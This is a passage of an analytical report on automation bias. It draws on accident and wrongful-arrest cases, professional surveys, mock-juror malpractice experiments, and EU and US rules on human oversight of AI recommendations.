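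The trial provides little evidence about whether AI can correct a reviewer's judgement of a paper. The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because its designers allowed it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. This reduced false objections but probably left many misreadings unchallenged. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on a model called Llama, and the AI's feedback cited a table that already contained results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. When the system missed a misreading, its feedback could still prompt the reviewer to add detail, which might make the mistaken criticism more persuasive.

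## Accident reports, surveys and legal rules

Some of the best-known examples of automation bias come from accidents and wrongful arrests. Investigators can show how a failure happened, and they can recover details that controlled trials rarely record, such as the position of a thrust lever or how a suspect's photograph reached a witness. But because they study only cases that went wrong, they cannot tell how common such failures are. They also cannot rerun the event to see whether someone working without the automation would have avoided the failure.

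### A missing line call at Wimbledon

In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges with Hawk-Eye, which had previously reviewed only the calls that players challenged. During a fourth-round match on Centre Court, somebody accidentally turned the system off for three points. On one of them Sonay Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long, but the system made no call. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, stopped play and ordered the point replayed. Kartal's opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, had been one point from winning the game. She lost the game but won the match.

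The club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, blamed "human error", according to Associated Press' *Why is Wimbledon blaming human error for a mistake* (2025). Bolton said two other officials should have told Helwerth the system was down. Helwerth could also have made the call himself, as he had on the two previous points, and Bolton assumed he had not seen the ball properly. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he thought the ball was out.

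Hawk-Eye calls only balls that land out, so its silence normally means that the ball was in. An umpire who relied on that silence would have let play go on, which would have been an omission error. Helwerth stopped the point, so he did not simply accept the silence. Nobody noticed for three points that the system was off, which fits complacency better because it concerns how people monitored the equipment. Helwerth may have had the point replayed because he had a poor view of the ball, or because he saw it land out and was reluctant to decide without the machine. Only the second reason would resemble automation bias, and it is unclear from the public accounts which one applied.

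In an article posted by Armstrong (2025) for City St George's, University of London, the management professor Feng Li blames the institution instead. Li argues that combining people with new technology often makes it unclear who is responsible, and that Wimbledon seemed to offer no formal challenge or human override. Bolton's account suggests that the umpire had the power to make the call. The two accounts are compatible, because an official who rarely needs such a power may hesitate to use it in front of a full stadium.

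### The Sriwijaya Air crash

In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, had malfunctioned. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety agency, found that the left thrust lever moved back to as low as 34% while the right one stayed at about 92%, and that the pilots could have noticed the problem from the engine readings, the position of the levers or the angle of the aircraft (TimesLIVE, 2022).

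KNKT concluded that complacency and confirmation bias "may have led to reduced monitoring" of the instruments, according to AviationPros' *Pilot Complacency Partly To Blame for 2021 Indonesia Jet Crash* (2022). The confirmation bias was the pilots' belief that the aircraft was turning right, as they had commanded, when it was rolling left.

Later accounts are less cautious. Spichak (2024), in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, presents the crash as an example of deadly automation bias and writes that the bias prevented the pilots from monitoring the aircraft. This treats as a cause what KNKT considered only a possible contribution, and it replaces KNKT's term, complacency, with automation bias. The two concepts overlap, but KNKT was describing pilots who failed to notice a malfunction, not pilots who followed wrong advice.

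KNKT also found causes outside the cockpit. The South China Morning Post reports that maintenance logs had recorded 65 problems with the autothrottle since 2013, which the airline had not resolved. AviationPros' *Faulty System Combined With Pilot Error Led To Boeing 737 Crash* adds that the airline had not adequately trained its pilots to recover from a stall or an unintended roll. KNKT's report also covers problems with a separate monitor that was supposed to disengage the autothrottle when the thrust of the two engines diverged. Better maintenance or training might have saved the aircraft even with inattentive pilots.

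A flight recorder stores the position of the levers but not where the pilots were looking. Investigators therefore cannot tell from it whether a pilot never checked the instruments or looked at them without taking them in, as some students did in the life-support simulation.

### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, a crime he had not committed. The *New York Times* reported the case that June. The Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial-recognition software, which returned Williams's driving-licence photograph as a possible match. In the document they sent to Detroit, the state police warned that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

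Detectives then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had seen the theft only on video. Police held Williams for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

Critics often cite Williams's arrest as an example of automation bias, and the police did act on a match without checking where he was at the time of the crime. But Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy detective work rather than the software. The detectives also had what looked like a second piece of evidence, the contractor's identification, and may have relied on that more than on the match.

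That identification was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor was comparing faces with the same video, so if the resemblance caused the software to err, it was likely to mislead her too. Treating her choice as independent confirmation is correlation neglect, the mistake radiologists made when they combined an AI's reading with their own. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed not to make arrests based only on a facial-recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

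### What professionals say and what they do

Surveys cover far more people than accident reports, but they record what people say about their own behaviour. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes because of AI. The figures cover many kinds of jobs and do not distinguish people who skipped a check once from those who never check. The 56% figure may also be too low, because people cannot report mistakes they never discovered.

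In the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues, the participants, mostly nurses, reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They accepted correct recommendations much more often, so their behaviour changed in the same direction as their trust. They may have accepted bad advice because they could not distinguish it well enough from good advice, rather than because they ignored their own doubts.

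Participants did not get better at rejecting wrong recommendations as they learned that the AI made mistakes. They accepted 28 of 68 wrong recommendations (41%) the first time they saw one, and 346 of 680 (51%) after that, despite getting feedback after each case. The later cases may have been harder to judge. Participants also decided whether to accept each recommendation before answering the trust questions on the same screen, so some may have chosen a trust rating to fit their decision.

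Legal concerns, as well as trust, affect whether professionals follow an AI. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors interviewed about AI in psychiatry worried about their legal position if they departed from its recommendations. One expected that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient then died. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

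### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

Bettelheim (November 2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who disagree with an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The main evidence is an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in written cases about a radiologist whose reading of a scan had missed either a brain bleed that led to irreversible brain damage or a lung cancer that led to the patient's death.

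When the AI correctly flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Fewer did so when the AI had also missed the problem, or when they learned the AI's error rate. Bernstein says that missing something an AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025)).

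These results apply only to doctors who reject a true objection. A doctor who rejects a false one has usually harmed nobody and has no lawsuit to fear. But she does not know beforehand whether the objection is true. If she accepts it, the likely downside is an unnecessary scan, which mostly burdens the patient and the insurer. A jury may hold the AI's warning against her if she rejects it and is wrong.

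This gives doctors a reason to accept objections they do not believe, just as Albright's judges may have followed a recommendation because it protected them from blame. Bernstein calls the likely result defensive medicine. This practice would not necessarily make patients less safe. Suppose that in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, all the doctor's original mistakes are missed clots. If she accepts 60% of true objections and 20% of false ones, she misses 52 clots and orders 9 unnecessary scans. Accepting every objection out of fear would reduce the missed clots to 20 but increase the unnecessary scans to 45. Fear of a lawsuit does more harm when the AI raises many false objections or when the extra treatment is dangerous.

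The same team then tested whether the way a radiologist uses AI affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about the missed brain bleed. The AI had flagged the scan in every version. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

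The second radiologist both read the scan twice and decided first, so the experiment cannot show which of these impressed the jurors. Both radiologists also reached the same wrong answer, so a hospital could adopt the second procedure and reduce its legal risk without catching any more bleeds. This is realistic because the veterinary radiologists who decided first almost never revised their answers.

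An experiment on cancer treatment produced partly different results. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a doctor whose patient was harmed by chemotherapy. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American malpractice cases usually go before lay jurors. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

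| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups rated the doctor less reasonable for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, rejecting it made no significant difference to the rating. The American result matches an earlier finding from 2,000 adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). A doctor who overrides an AI to give standard care therefore seems to be in a safer position than the November headline suggests.

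The evidence for this is weaker among the German physicians. Their ratings are compatible with a penalty of up to 0.67 points for rejecting nonstandard advice, almost as large as the 0.72-point penalty for rejecting standard advice.

American adults rated a doctor 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. The two German groups also rated doctors higher for both doses when the AI agreed, though two of those four differences could be due to chance. An AI's agreement can thus help protect a doctor from blame even when the treatment harms the patient, which makes a false confirmation more comfortable for the doctor than it should be.

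Mock jurors read a short summary and answer alone, while real jurors hear experts, receive instructions on the law and deliberate. Most malpractice claims end before trial, though settlements depend partly on what the parties expect a jury to do. Instructions on the law may change whom jurors blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a third of 199 mock jurors assigned some fault to an AI system. After learning that an AI cannot legally bear fault, they often moved that share to its user or to the victim.

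Sánchez cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that doctors have no general duty to follow an AI, even one that is more accurate than they are. On this view, doctors might have to justify departing from a tool if their institution has endorsed it and they can interpret its output, but they could also be negligent if they follow output that contradicts the clinical signs.

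The American Medical Association wants new laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law protected those who followed wrong AI advice but not those who rejected correct advice, it would give doctors another reason to defer to the AI.

### European and American rules

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely automatically or too heavily on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, a description that fits AI validation.

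Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since teaching students about it did not reduce their omission errors in Skitka's study. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a provider to show that users catch the system's mistakes.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police where it considers this disproportionate. The Detroit case shows why "separately" should be read strictly. Two officers who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may make the same mistake, so at least one of them should look for other evidence, such as an alibi.

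These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For uses such as law enforcement, employment and education, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028.

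In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers automation bias when it decides whether software counts as a medical device. The agency oversees devices, but Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals. FDA guidance (2026) sets out four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information, and must support a professional's decision or make recommendations. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

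The 2026 guidance moved automation bias from the third condition to the fourth. Previously, a high level of automation or an urgent decision could mean that software was directing a professional instead of supporting one. Now the FDA considers these factors mainly in judging whether the professional can review the advice independently, although the National Law Review notes that some of the older language on urgent decisions remains. The FDA also used to insist on more than one recommendation, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

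According to examples in the guidance, software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can fall outside the device rules, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours or analyses a scan cannot. An AI check on the diagnosis of an emergency patient with chest pain could therefore count as a device because the decision is urgent, even if the AI uses only the written record.

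The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004. The criticism of the citation is fair, but later experiments with radiologists, nurses and physicians have also found this bias. The evidence on whether urgency increases it is more mixed, as the experiment with pathologists under time pressure showed.

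A more serious weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what the software enables a professional to do, so software can satisfy it by displaying its reasons even if busy doctors seldom read them. Looking at the evidence may not be enough either, since most of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis in the life-support simulation had opened the readings that contradicted it.

### Whether a duty to oversee AI can work

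Critics of human oversight argue that a legal duty achieves little if the overseer lacks the time, information or authority to disagree. A clinical officer who sees six patients an hour has ten minutes for each, including the examination and notes. An umpire who has not been told that the cameras are off lacks basic information about the system he is overseeing. A hotline worker who needs a supervisor's approval to reject a risk score has only partial authority to do so.

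On this view, the duty can make matters worse by giving the organisation someone to blame. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim argue that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as controlling the technology. They say people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sell the AI, the health systems that adopt it or its regulators.

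Defenders can reply that the duty should also cover the conditions of the work. Article 26 of the AI Act partly does this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* similarly proposes that institutions should share the burden of justifying how doctors use AI, since they are better placed to monitor it. There is also evidence that oversight can work under good conditions. The child-protection workers in Allegheny County, who had information of their own, often did not follow risk scores that were wrongly low.

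The reply is more convincing about information and authority than about time. An employer can give staff access to records and the power to overrule an AI at fairly low cost, but giving every doctor ten more minutes per patient means hiring more doctors. The AI Act sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload, so an employer could appoint a trained overseer with full authority and still leave them too busy to check. A regulator could test for this by inserting known errors into the AI's output, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients, and counting how many the staff catch during a normal shift.
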